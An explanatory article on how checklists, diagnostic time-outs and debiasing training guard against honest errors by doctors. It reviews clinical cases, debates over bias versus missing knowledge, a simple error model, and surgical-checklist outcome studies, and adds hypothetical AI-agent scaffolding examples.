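# Checklists, diagnostic time-outs and debiasing training as protections against honest expert error

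## Honest errors by experts, and three procedures against them

A checklist is a written list of steps or questions that people go through at a set moment in their work. A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause in which a clinician reconsiders the working diagnosis. Debiasing training aims to reduce systematic errors of judgement in later decisions. Hospitals and medical schools use all three to guard against mistakes by people who are trying to get things right. Developers can also build versions of them for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and take several steps towards a goal.

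*What's the Trouble?* (Groopman, 2007) describes a mistake of this sort. A forest ranger in his early forties came to an emergency room near Halifax, Nova Scotia, with chest pain. Pat Croskerry, the physician in charge, questioned and examined him. The ranger was very fit, had never smoked and had no family history of heart attack. Croskerry ordered a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (which records the heart's electrical activity) and a blood test for enzymes that indicate heart damage. All the results were normal. Croskerry told the ranger that he had probably strained a muscle, and put his own suspicion of a heart problem at "about zero". The ranger returned the next morning with a heart attack, which he survived. His pain had been unstable angina, which can precede a heart attack. According to Croskerry, half of such cases do not show on an electrocardiogram, and the enzymes stay normal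 until the heart muscle is damaged.

The ranger could not judge what Croskerry told him, because he could not read the tracing or know that three normal tests left the question open. Economists call services like this credence goods. The client relies on the expert both to diagnose the problem and to fix it, and often cannot tell even afterwards whether the advice was sound. The obvious danger in such a market is fraud, where an expert knowingly misleads the client, as when a garage replaces a part that works. An honest error is a wrong judgement or act by someone who is trying to get it right. Croskerry's error was honest, because he believed what he said and gained nothing by it.

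The usual medical definition of a diagnostic error takes no account of intention. The US National Academies count any failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient (as reported in *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, Yen, Epling and colleagues, 2026). Such errors are common. *Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015) cites a review that found about 20 diagnostic errors in every 1,000 primary care visits.

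Pay and penalties work by changing what an expert chooses to do, but an expert who believes a wrong diagnosis is right sees no choice to make. A fine for skimping would not have applied to Croskerry, since a colleague later told him that he would have ordered fewer tests himself. Lawsuits are also less effective when experts can make honest mistakes. *Doing Less for More* (2025) presents an economic model of such markets, and in one version everyone knows that experts misdiagnose with some probability below one half. If diagnosis were perfect, a failed treatment would point to fraud and the client could sue. When the failure could also be an honest mistake, that possibility partly excuses the expert and makes cheating easier to hide. Reputation works only on errors that somebody notices. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024)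 models a market in which clients can recognise an individual expert but cannot observe the expert's ability. Often the expert cannot observe it well either. UCSF CODEX's *Primer 3*, a 2025 teaching text on diagnostic reasoning, notes that clinicians do not routinely hear about the diagnoses they got wrong. Croskerry heard because the ranger returned to the same hospital and a colleague mentioned it. Incentives can still help indirectly, by making it worthwhile for an expert to buy a better instrument or adopt a checking procedure, but the procedure then has to catch the error.

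### Omissions, knowledge gaps and misjudgements

Honest errors involve different kinds of failure, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For the AI examples, suppose a shop owner who cannot read code asks an AI agent to repair her website's checkout page, which puts her in roughly the same position as the ranger.

An omission is a known step left out through forgetting or haste. Groopman admits to one from 1979, when he was treating a young man with bone cancer whose chemotherapy had left him with few white blood cells. When the patient developed a fever, Groopman began his usual head-to-toe examination, but the man looked exhausted, so Groopman stopped before asking him to roll over. Later that day the patient was in septic shock from an abscess on his buttock, though he survived. Groopman skipped a step he knew and normally took, but more out of sympathy than hurry, so the case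 doesn't fit the definition exactly. The shop owner's agent makes an omission if its instructions include running the website's tests and it reports the repair finished without running them.

A knowledge gap is an error that a person or system makes because it lacks a necessary fact or skill. Mackenzie and Royce (2020), writing on PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), discuss a late diagnosis of endometriosis, a common gynaecological condition. They attribute the delay partly to shortcomings in the clinicians' understanding of the disease. Taking more care can't make up for a fact the doctor never learned. The agent makes the same kind of error if it writes a request to the payment company in a format that the company withdrew after the model's training ended, and nothing in the website's files shows the new format.

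In a misjudgement, the person or system has the needed information but weighs it wrongly. Groopman's example is Harrison Alter, an emergency physician in Arizona who had seen dozens of cases of viral pneumonia in three weeks. A woman in her sixties arrived short of breath and feverish. Her lungs sounded clear, her X-ray lacked the usual white streaks and her white-cell count was normal, all of which counted against pneumonia. Her blood was slightly acidic. Alter decided that she had early pneumonia. A colleague saw within minutes that she had aspirin poisoning. Alter had been drilled on this condition in training, and he said she was "an absolutely classic case". The agent would make a similar error if it read a log showing that checkout failures began when the owner changed a tax table, but blamed the payment company because the last six faults came from there.

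Real cases mix skipped steps with misjudgements. Alter's patient had told him that she had taken "a few aspirin", and he never asked how many. She had taken several dozen. A procedure that prompted him to ask might have led him to the right diagnosis without improving his judgement.

Any of these can also be a confident error, meaning an honest error that the person or system making it does not doubt. Croskerry's "about zero" is an example. A doctor who has no doubts has no reason to order another test, ask a colleague or warn the patient. Ely and Graber (2016), in *Preventing Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care*, write that a physician's confidence in a diagnosis is poorly correlated with its accuracy, so feeling sure is a bad guide to when a check is needed. In a 2025 analysis of malpractice claims against general practitioners, *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through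 patients' and physicians' perceptions*, one patient objected less to the mistake than to the doctors' certainty, which "turned out to be wrong in my case". An observer can detect an AI agent's doubt only from its output, such as a caveat, a request for help or a low stated probability. The shop owner's agent would make a confident error if it reported, without any caveat, that the checkout page now works when it does not.

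### What each procedure asks of its user

The best-known medical checklist is the World Health Organization (WHO) Surgical Safety Checklist. Its 19 items fit on one page, and the operating team goes through them aloud at three pauses. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser, Berry and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of the checklist in eight hospitals. Later studies of its effect on patients have given mixed results. A slightly shortened version of the checklist follows.

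| Pause | Sample items |
|---|---|
| Sign in, before anaesthesia | Has the patient confirmed identity, site, procedure and consent? Is the site marked? Is there a known allergy? Is there a risk of losing more than 500 ml of blood? |
| Time-out, before the first incision | Has everyone introduced themselves by name and role? Has the patient had antibiotics within the last 60 minutes? What are the critical or non-routine steps? |
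| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | Are the counts of instruments, sponges and needles complete? Do the specimen labels carry the patient's name? What are the key concerns for recovery? |

One person, often a nurse, runs the checklist. The manual that WHO (2009) issued with it gives this coordinator the power to keep the team from moving to the next phase until every item is dealt with, and warns that using this power may irritate colleagues. Most items require no new knowledge. The manual describes many of them as steps that hospitals already accept as routine but rarely follow in full, so the checklist mainly targets omissions. A few items serve a different purpose, such as the one that requires the surgeon to say aloud which steps are unusual. A nurse or anaesthetist may then learn something that only the surgeon knew, or may object.

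A diagnostic time-out is a pause to check a judgement, whereas the surgical time-out before incision mostly checks actions. Ely and Graber describe a diagnostic time-out for family doctors. The doctor starts with a bias checklist, a list of questions about their own thinking. Did I accept the first diagnosis that came to mind? Did the patient arrive with a label that may be wrong? Is there anything that does not fit? Did I take the history and look at the X-rays myself? Am I tired, angry or behind schedule? The doctor then turns to a content checklist, a list of subject matter to review, in this case the possible causes of the patient's main symptom. The list for shortness of breath has 31 entries, roughly in order of frequency, and marks those that doctors commonly miss. Aspirin appears in the twenty-first entry. Alter knew all about aspirin poisoning, and if he had used such a list he would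 have come across the word, though he might have read past it.

Ely and Graber estimate that going through the list takes under two minutes. They suggest reading it aloud in front of the patient, after explaining the diagnosis and the plan, because patients often add to their history when they hear it. Other versions use different questions. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* recommends imagining a future in which the current diagnosis has proved wrong. A hospital version, the Child Health Patient Safety Organization's *Team Diagnostic Timeout Template*, includes nurses, specialists and the family, and has them ask whether only the suspected organ could cause the symptoms and whether they have ruled out the worst case.

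The trigger for the pause matters as much as its questions. The children's hospital template lists uncertainty about the diagnosis and a "gut feeling" among its triggers, but neither will arise when everyone is sure. It also lists events, such as a transfer to another unit or a patient's failure to improve. In *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting*, Huang, Kriegel, Wheaton and colleagues (2018) used the electronic record to prompt clinicians, whether or not they had doubts, to reflect on the diagnosis when a patient came to urgent care for the second time within two weeks. That prompt would have come too late for the ranger, whose second visit was for the heart attack. Ely and Graber's advice to take a time-out even when the diagnosis seems straightforward would have covered his first visit, but only if Croskerry had followed it in a case that did not worry him.

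A debiasing lesson happens away from the patient, sometimes years before the decision it is supposed to improve. It typically presents a real case, identifies the bias and supplies a question to ask next time. Croskerry, who trained as an experimental psychologist before he became a doctor, now uses the ranger in his teaching as an example of judging a patient by how closely he resembles the typical sufferer. Etchells's commentary is a written lesson of this type. A man of 61 had burning pain and numbness in his left foot, which his doctor attributed to nerve damage. He made six more visits in two months and received the same diagnosis each time. The cause was a blocked artery, and the man lost the leg above the knee. Etchells identifies two faults in the case, premature closure, which is committing to a conclusion before there is enough information for it, and anchoring, which is holding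 on to a first impression as new information comes in. The reader learns to guard against premature closure by asking what else it could be, and by recalling that 15% of patients in studies of foot pain in primary care had poor arterial supply. To avoid anchoring, the reader learns to look for facts that would upset the diagnosis, such as whether the other foot is also affected, because nerve damage of this kind usually affects both.

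Classroom versions often pack the questions into a mnemonic. AHRQ describes one called SLOW: *sure* about that, and why; *look* at the data for what is lacking; what if the *opposite* is true; and what is the *worst case*. In *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, Chew, van Merrienboer, Durning and colleagues (2017) gave final-year medical students a tutorial on a similar mnemonic and tested them two weeks later on ten written cases. The questions overlap heavily with those of a time-out, but after a lesson nobody stands at the bedside to ask them, so the doctor has to remember to. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a 2026 review, calls awareness alone a weak intervention because biases operate when the clinician believes the matter is settled. The review takes up Croskerry's own proposal, a prompt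 that interrupts the doctor at a point fixed in advance.

### Writing the procedures into a scaffold

Fixing the point in advance is easy in software. A scaffold is the software around a model that sets its steps, tools and checks. The model by itself takes in text and produces text. The scaffold gives it the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and determines when the job is over. A developer who wants an agent to follow a procedure can therefore put the procedure in the scaffold instead of relying on the model to start it.

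For an agent, the surgical checklist becomes a set of required steps. The scaffold for the shop owner's repair could hold back the "finished" message until the agent has saved a copy of the old page, run the tests and completed a trial purchase. The developer has to decide whether the scaffold accepts the model's report that it ran the tests, or runs them itself and checks the result. WHO's checklist uses both methods. The coordinator looks at the mark on the patient's skin, but takes the anaesthetist's word that the machine check is complete. A scaffold that runs the tests itself performs an outside check, which is a test of an agent's work by a rule, program, model or person other than the agent.

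For a time-out, the scaffold would insert a message at a chosen event, such as a second failed attempt, a complaint from the owner or the moment before the agent deletes anything. The message might prompt the model to list the log lines that its current explanation doesn't account for, and two other causes that could produce the same failures. Huang and colleagues' trigger already works much like this, with a doctor in place of the model.

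A developer can try to debias an agent in two ways. One is to write a standing instruction into the scaffold, for example that the current fault may not have the same cause as earlier ones and that the agent should compare dates before naming a cause. The other is to train the model further on cases in which the familiar explanation is wrong. This second method changes the model rather than the scaffold, and is closer to what a medical school does.

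Unlike the nurse with the clipboard, a scaffold can stop the agent every time without tiring or starting a quarrel. But when it prompts the agent to reconsider, the reply comes from the same model that made the mistake. Ely and Graber call their time-out a second opinion from yourself, and an agent that showed no doubt the first time may give the same answer with new reasons. The evidence for each procedure therefore has to show whether it catches skipped steps, missing facts or findings given the wrong weight. For AI agents, it also has to show whether anything in the scaffold can catch an error that the agent makes confidently and in good faith.

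## What a checking procedure can catch in theory

A checking procedure prevents a wrong diagnosis only if something triggers it in a case where the answer is wrong, someone carries it out, its questions cover and reveal the error, and the expert then corrects it. It can also do harm by making an expert doubt a right answer. The following model, which is this reference's own, illustrates how the chances of these events combine, using assumed values.

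Errors remaining = e(1 − f·t·k·s·r) + (1 − e)·f·a·h

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Error rate before any check | 10% |
| f | Share of cases in which people really carry out the procedure | 0.8 |
| t | Chance that something triggers it when the answer is wrong | 1 |
| k | Chance that its questions cover the error | 0.5 |
| s | Chance that it then reveals the error | 0.6 |
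| r | Chance that the expert then corrects the error | 0.8 |
| a | Chance that it casts doubt on a right answer | 0.05 |
| h | Chance that the expert then changes the right answer to a wrong one | 0.2 |

The first term counts the errors that survive the check, and the second counts the new errors the check creates. Each chance from t to r assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chances are multiplied together. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* (Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie, 2023) gives the rate of diagnostic failure across medicine as 10 to 15%. The value for e is at the low end of that range.

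Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases start out wrong. Staff carry out the procedure in 80 of these, its questions cover the error in 40, it reveals the error in 24, and the expert corrects 19. Staff also check 720 of the 900 right answers. The procedure casts doubt on 36 of them, and experts change 7 of those to wrong answers. That leaves 81 of the original errors and 7 new ones, an error rate of 8.8%, even though no step fails more than half the time.

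The procedure flags 60 cases, 24 wrong and 36 right. An expert who gets a flag is therefore more likely to be right than wrong, and may learn to ignore flags, which would lower r. Of the 740 checked cases that draw no flag, 56 are wrong, so passing the check lowers the chance of error only from 10% to about 7.6%.

With these values, the procedure corrects more errors than it creates only if the starting error rate is above 4%. Croskerry and his co-authors say the rate in radiology, dermatology and pathology is probably under 5%. In primary care, where the review cited by Etchells found about 20 errors per 1,000 visits, the same procedure would correct about 4 errors and create about 8, unless it raised fewer doubts about right answers in easy cases. This is a reason to save such checks for cases where errors are common.

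Omissions are easier to catch. A surgical checklist item on whether the patient has had antibiotics covers that omission completely, and the team can see the answer and act on it. If k is 1 and s and r are both 0.95, the check would remove 72% of such omissions even if staff skipped it one time in five.

### When the pause depends on doubt

The example assumes that the procedure applies to every case. Suppose doctors pause only when they feel unsure, which happens with one wrong diagnosis in five. Then t is 0.2, and the share of errors removed falls from 19% to about 4%, leaving about 96 of the original 100 errors per 1,000 cases. Doctors would presumably pause less often over right answers too. If a fell in the same proportion, to 0.01, the procedure would add one or two new errors, for a total of about 98. If a stayed at 0.05, the total would rise to 103.

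A pause of this kind never catches an error made with confidence. The people who most need the pause may also be the least likely to take it. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020) report in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* that weaker performers greatly overestimate their abilities and do not revise that opinion after seeing how others perform.

Some safeguards take the decision away from the expert. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes a range of "forcing functions", from gentle nudges to absolute constraints. At the strict end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody can give one by mistake. This works equally well whether or not the nurse is sure. Nothing so simple exists for a wrong diagnosis, but a rule can at least set when a diagnostic time-out happens.

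In the example, better compliance alone would prevent few errors. If staff carried out the procedure every time, they would catch more errors but also turn more right answers into wrong ones, so 85 errors would remain instead of 88. If the procedure's questions covered every error, 69 would remain. What the questions should cover depends on why experts go wrong, and researchers disagree about that.

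### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

*Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes a 55-year-old man who came to a walk-in clinic near closing time on a busy day. He had been constipated for four days, with pain in his lower back and abdomen and tingling in his legs. The physician examined him briefly and prescribed a stronger laxative. That night he could not urinate. An emergency physician suspected cauda equina syndrome, in which something presses on the nerves at the base of the spine. A scan confirmed it, and the man recovered after immediate surgery.

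Both sides of the dispute start from the theory that people think in two ways: a fast, automatic way, as when a doctor recognises a familiar rash, and a slow, deliberate way. Psychologists have a rule of thumb that people spend about 95% of their time in the fast mode. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues describe growing consensus on the theory but plenty of controversy about what follows from it.

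The first disagreement is over where errors begin. Croskerry defends the bias account, which holds that fast thinking relies on mental shortcuts that usually work but also produce predictable errors called biases. Doctors seldom correct these errors because the process is largely unconscious. Croskerry and colleagues suggest that the clinic physician accepted the complaint as the patient had framed it, stopped at the first explanation and did not consider the symptoms that did not fit. Tiredness may have made this more likely.

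Geoff Norman, Sandra Monteiro and others trace most errors to gaps in knowledge. In *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, Pelaccia, Sherbino, Norman and colleagues (2024) compare the two kinds of thinking to engines and knowledge to the fuel. Fast thinking draws on remembered patients and slow thinking on formal rules, so either can fail when that knowledge is lacking. On this view, the clinic physician may never have seen a case like this one, or may not have linked constipation and back pain closely enough for the right diagnosis to come to mind.

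Researchers also disagree about whether slow thinking corrects bias. Croskerry and colleagues hold that once a bias has occurred, only slow thinking can deal with it, though they grant that a doctor can also apply a bad rule carefully. Their opponents see no reason to expect slow thinking to be more accurate, since it relies heavily on working memory, which is limited. Pelaccia and colleagues cite a study in which giving doctors longer to read heart tracings and chest X-rays slightly raised both the number of abnormalities they caught and the number of false alarms, so overall accuracy was nearly constant between 5 and 20 seconds. In the model's terms, both s and a rose. But looking at an image for 20 seconds is very different from reconsidering a patient's history, so the result is only weak evidence against a proper diagnostic time-out.

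The two sides also disagree about whether doctors who err already had the knowledge they needed. Croskerry and colleagues wrote in 2023 that about 75% of diagnostic failures appear to have a cognitive origin, and cited several studies in which missing knowledge was not a significant source of error. The 75% figure can't settle the matter, because "cognitive" is a broad label. UCSF's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence* counts inadequate knowledge as a cognitive error, alongside faulty reasoning. Teachers still present the bias account as established. Ginsburg's 2025 lecture for first-year residents, *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, starts from the premise that medical errors are largely due to cognition rather than lack of knowledge.

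Evidence for the other side comes from EMOttawa, an emergency medicine blog, which reports that clinicians who think of the correct diagnosis within the first minutes are right 95% of the time, compared with 20% for those who do not think of it early. This suggests that when the correct diagnosis does not occur to doctors early, further reasoning rarely leads them to it. But the same gap would appear if doctors fixed on their first idea and stopped looking, which is the bias account of these errors.

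The disagreement is partly about words. Pelaccia and colleagues use "knowledge" to cover textbook facts, experience, and how readily a doctor can retrieve them. Suppose the clinic physician could have defined cauda equina syndrome in an exam but did not think of it that evening. Croskerry would call this a bias, while Pelaccia would call it poorly organised knowledge. Nobody can settle the question from the written record, and Croskerry and colleagues concede that their case descriptions don't show which kind of thinking the physician used. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), which defends the bias account against Norman, grants that the steps of a diagnosis are rapid, rarely documented and sometimes hidden even from the clinician. Most claims that a bias caused a particular error therefore rest on a judgement someone made afterwards.

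### Can experts agree on which bias a case shows?

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested that judgement in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* They wrote eight cases in which two diagnoses were about equally likely. In one, as EMOttawa describes it, pain in the lower right abdomen could have meant appendicitis or an abscess of the ovary and fallopian tube. The participants were 37 physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine who had a special interest in such errors. They read each case and picked the biases they saw from a list. For each participant, half the cases ended in a way that implied the treating doctor's diagnosis was right, and the other half implied it was wrong.

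Participants reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an error. Since either outcome was equally plausible in each case, the doctors described had reasoned no worse in the cases that ended badly. Participants also could not agree on which biases were present. Agreement scores for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

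Overlapping labels may explain some of this. UCSF puts anchoring and premature closure in one entry, and two reviewers who saw the same fault could easily have named it differently. The study was also small, and Norman and Monteiro, who reject the bias account, were among its authors. But overlap would not explain why a bad outcome doubled the number of biases reviewers found. Reviews of real errors always start from a bad outcome, so they will tend to find biases whether or not biases caused the harm. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 trainee doctors each presented a case of their own and, with reference lists to help them, named an average of 3.7 biases. That is close to the figure for Zwaan's cases with bad outcomes. Eleven of the 24 also named gaps in knowledge.

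The experiment does not show that biases are harmless. Croskerry and colleagues cite a few experiments in which a bias led doctors to the wrong diagnosis, though they admit that the medical evidence was "still scarce". Croskerry also favours a more thorough review than reading a case summary. In what he calls a cognitive autopsy, a trained interviewer reconstructs what the doctor was thinking, which Zwaan's physicians could not do because they had no doctor to interview.

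The result does more to weaken the case for bias training. Croskerry and colleagues say that people who try to reduce their biases should be good at detecting them, in themselves and in others. If physicians with a special interest in the subject cannot agree on the biases in a finished case, a doctor in the middle of a shift has little chance of spotting their own.

### Predictions for each procedure

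The two accounts lead to different expectations about checklists and pauses, because they imply different values of k and s for the same procedure.

| Procedure | If biases cause most errors | If missing knowledge causes most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Content checklist | Helps when an item reopens a question the doctor had closed, though a doctor who feels sure may skim it | Helps most, by supplying a disease that did not come to mind, provided it is on the list and the doctor can recognise it |
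| Bias checklist | Helps with any disease, if doctors can spot their own biases | Helps little, because the questions contain no medical facts, and may unsettle right answers |
| Second look with no new information | Helps widely, by giving slow thinking a turn, and most in misleading cases | Helps only doctors who had the knowledge and did not use it |

In the constipation case, a content checklist would have shown the physician the words "cauda equina syndrome". A bias checklist would have prompted the physician to consider whether anything did not fit. This might have drawn attention to the tingling legs, but the physician would still have had to know what that symptom can mean. A second look has the same limit. On the knowledge account, it should do little for students on hard cases, because they lack the facts, or for specialists on easy ones, because they were right the first time.

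A bias checklist also requires more of its user. According to Hartigan and colleagues, for debiasing to work, a doctor has to know the common biases, notice one in action, decide to intervene and apply a suitable remedy, all without becoming paralysed. Each step can fail, and together the steps make up much of s and r. Croskerry and colleagues acknowledge that even a doctor who suspects a bias may be unable to shake off the conviction it produced.

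The clearest test is to give similar groups of doctors the two kinds of checklist on the same cases, and researchers have since made such comparisons. It is easier to tell from the results which procedure to use than which theory is right. Croskerry and colleagues expect casual or limited attempts at debiasing to fail, and call for repeated, forceful efforts that doctors keep up for life, so they can say that a one-page bias checklist failed because it was too weak. The other side can explain a successful second look by saying that it brought out knowledge the doctor already had.

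### Checks that share the expert's error

Whichever account is right, a check works badly when it relies on the same knowledge and information as the original answer. Suppose one doctor makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a second doctor reviews the same cases and is right in 90% of them. If her errors are unrelated to his, she will catch 90 of his 100. But if 60 of his errors come from something neither doctor knows, she will repeat those 60 and, at 90% accuracy on the other 40, catch only 36. She can still be right in 90% of all 1,000 cases, so her overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of his errors she will catch.

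A doctor who rechecks a case alone has the same memory and notes as before. Croskerry could have reread the three normal results repeatedly without learning that the ranger's heart was in danger. A different doctor may know more, but can still make the same error by relying on the first doctor's account of the problem.

Croskerry and colleagues describe a fatal case of this. A psychiatric hospital sent a 19-year-old woman to an emergency department to "rule out pneumonia". She was anxious and breathing fast, her heart rate was high, and she took birth control pills, which raise the risk of blood clots. The trainee who saw her blamed anxiety for her symptoms and asked his senior to check the chest X-ray. The senior doctor correctly found no pneumonia and agreed to send her back. She died of clots in her lungs before she left. The senior doctor's review was correct but limited to the question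 the trainee had brought.

One remedy is to keep the first opinion from the second doctor. Some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have seen the patient, and Croskerry's group suggests that doctors discourage colleagues from passing on a diagnosis too early. In 2013 the group knew of no published examples of the practice. It would help with errors that come from a misleading summary, but not with a gap in knowledge that most of the profession shares, such as the poor understanding of endometriosis behind the late diagnosis discussed earlier.

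The same reasoning applies to the shop owner's AI agent. If the agent wrote its payment request in a withdrawn format because its training ended before the change, a second copy of the model will probably approve the request. If the agent tests the request against a simulated payment company that it wrote itself, the test will also pass, because the simulation will accept the old format. A trial purchase through the real payment company would fail, because the company's system rejects that format. But a trial purchase catches only faults that stop a sale, so it wouldn't reveal that the page charged the wrong tax.

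## Patient outcomes with and without checklists in hospitals

If the model above is roughly right, a surgical checklist should improve patient outcomes, since most of its items target omissions. Studies covering several hundred thousand operations have found mixed results. After hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell by nearly half in one group of eight but barely changed across a whole Canadian province.

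Deaths and complications matter most to patients, but they are only a rough measure of error. Complications can follow faultless care, and a patient who isn't given a needed antibiotic usually doesn't get an infection. A checklist could therefore catch many omissions but hardly change the death rate. Researchers also have to separate the checklist's effect from other changes in the same hospitals, and much of the disagreement comes from how they tried to do this.

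### Eight hospitals before and after

The simplest method is to compare the same hospitals before and after they adopt a checklist. Haynes and colleagues did this in 2007 and 2008 at hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, in rural Tanzania. At each hospital, a full-time data collector tracked patients aged 16 and over who had surgery other than heart surgery in up to four operating rooms, following them until they went home or for 30 days. The study included 3,733 patients before the checklist was adopted and 3,955 after.

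| Hospitals | Complications before | Complications after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 11.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Four in high-income countries | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Four in low- or middle-income countries | 11.7% | 6.8% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The fall in deaths at the four richer hospitals could easily have been due to chance. The other changes in the table are unlikely to be due to chance, but the study had no control group of similar hospitals that went without the checklist over the same months, so results might have improved anyway. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year for this reason, and argued that complications don't normally fall by a third in so short a time. They also found no change in the share of urgent cases or day cases.

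Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew someone was studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. A data collector was in the room for 37.5% of the patients, and adjusting for this made no difference to the result. That adjustment accounts only for the observer's presence, and all the staff presumably knew that their hospital had joined a WHO project even when no one was observing them.

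The programme also included much more than a checklist. The lead researchers visited each hospital, held a teleconference with its local team and sent a training video. Each local leader received a list of the hospital's own weak points. Three hospitals changed where staff gave antibiotics, because patients often waited a long time after a dose on the ward. The result therefore applies to the whole programme, and the study can't show how much the checklist itself contributed.

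At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96% with the checklist. Wound infections there fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, and complications of all kinds from 21.4% to 5.5%, so nearly all of the improvement was in infections. This is what one would expect if the checklist works by catching omissions. That hospital had an outsized effect on the total, but the complication rate across the other seven still fell substantially, from about 10% to 7%.

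Antibiotics probably don't account for all of the fall in wound infections. Across the eight hospitals, timely antibiotic use rose from 56% to 83% and wound infections fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research in which proper antibiotic use cut these infections by 33 to 88%. By a rough calculation, antibiotics could explain the whole fall only if they prevented about 87% of infections, close to the top of that range. If they prevented 60%, the infection rate would have fallen only to about 4.7%.

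At one of the richer hospitals, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff took all six of the tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was adopted. The checklist's team introductions and briefings may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how faithfully teams carried them out. Complications there may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the checklist, in which case the same may be true of part of the improvement at other hospitals.

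### Veterans' hospitals with and without team training

A control group helps with this problem, because a general improvement in surgery should appear in both groups. In *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical mortality*, Neily, Mills, Young-Xu and colleagues (2010) studied a programme that the US Veterans Health Administration was introducing hospital by hospital, using records of 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals between 2006 and 2008. Surgical teams at 74 of the hospitals had been through the training, and the other 34 hospitals were the control group.

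The programme taught teams to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it. It also taught them to recognise warning signs and to step back and reassess, as Guilford-Blake (2010) reported in *Team Training Slashes Surgical Morbidity, Study Says*. One of the researchers told her that better communication ultimately made the difference. Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals, according to a group of checklist supporters. Young-Xu, Neily, Mills and colleagues (2011) found in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* that complications also fell.

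The hospitals were not randomly assigned to training. Paddock, who covered the study for Medical News Today, noted that the hospitals thought to need training most may have received it first. Hospitals with unusually bad results one year tend to do better the next even if nothing changes, so that order could have made the training look more effective than it was. Veterans also differ from other surgical patients. More importantly for judging checklists, the checklist was only one part of the course. The study is reasonable evidence that training teams to talk to each other saves lives, but much weaker evidence about hospitals that adopt the checklist without the training.

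### Every hospital in Ontario

The developers of the surgical checklist have never visited most of the hospitals that use it. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks of the eight-hospital study, and WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly from July 2010 how often they used a checklist. The 101 Ontario hospitals in the analysis below all introduced one between June 2008 and September 2010.

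In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used the checklists' introduction as a natural experiment. For each hospital, they compared all operations in a three-month period ending three months before the checklist was introduced with those in a three-month period starting three months after. The comparison covered 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after. They took deaths and complications from the province's administrative health records and adjusted for differences in age, illness, type of operation and other factors.

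Deaths in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65% (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). At rates this low, that means about 9% fewer deaths, with a plausible range from 20% fewer to 3% more. The fall of nearly half in the eight hospitals is far outside that range. Complications went from 3.86% to 3.82% (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.90 to 1.03).

Wound infections, which had fallen steeply in the earlier study, were 0.61% before the checklist and 0.64% after. Among 17 specific complications, only unplanned returns to the operating room fell by more than chance would explain, from 1.94% to 1.78%. Deep-vein clots and ventilator use became slightly more common. A checklist is unlikely to have caused either increase, so something else was probably changing too, perhaps how hospitals coded their records. Administrative records are more reliable for deaths than for complications.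 Urbach and colleagues acknowledge that, for complications, these records are a poorer guide than a review of patients' charts and may have hidden some improvement.

Of the 101 hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five such changes, split between better and worse. A researcher at one of the six could have published an honest before-and-after study that showed a clear benefit, while researchers at the three with more complications would have had less reason to publish their results.

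### The dispute over Ontario

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard who supported the checklist, wrote an editorial to accompany the study. He thought the checklist had probably failed because it "was not actually used", as reported in The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* (2014). Hospitals assessed their own compliance, and he considered figures near 100% implausible. He also thought that three months was too short for an effect to appear, and that Ontario had made the checklist compulsory too soon, because regulation works best once a practice of unquestioned value has become normal.

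Four more critics wrote *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* (Longwoods, 2014). Two of them, Bryce Taylor and Richard Reznick, had led the Toronto part of the eight-hospital study, and the other two worked for the Scottish Government, which had its own checklist programme. Taylor, a former surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, recalled surgeons there who needed repeated reminders to go through the checklist thoughtfully instead of dismissing it.

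The objection that Ontario's measurements came too early is weak, because it also applies to the study by Haynes and colleagues, who resumed collecting data in the first week of checklist use and aimed to finish each phase at each hospital within three months. Ontario's second period began only after staff had had three months to get used to the checklist, and Urbach and colleagues found similar results when they tried longer and shorter periods.

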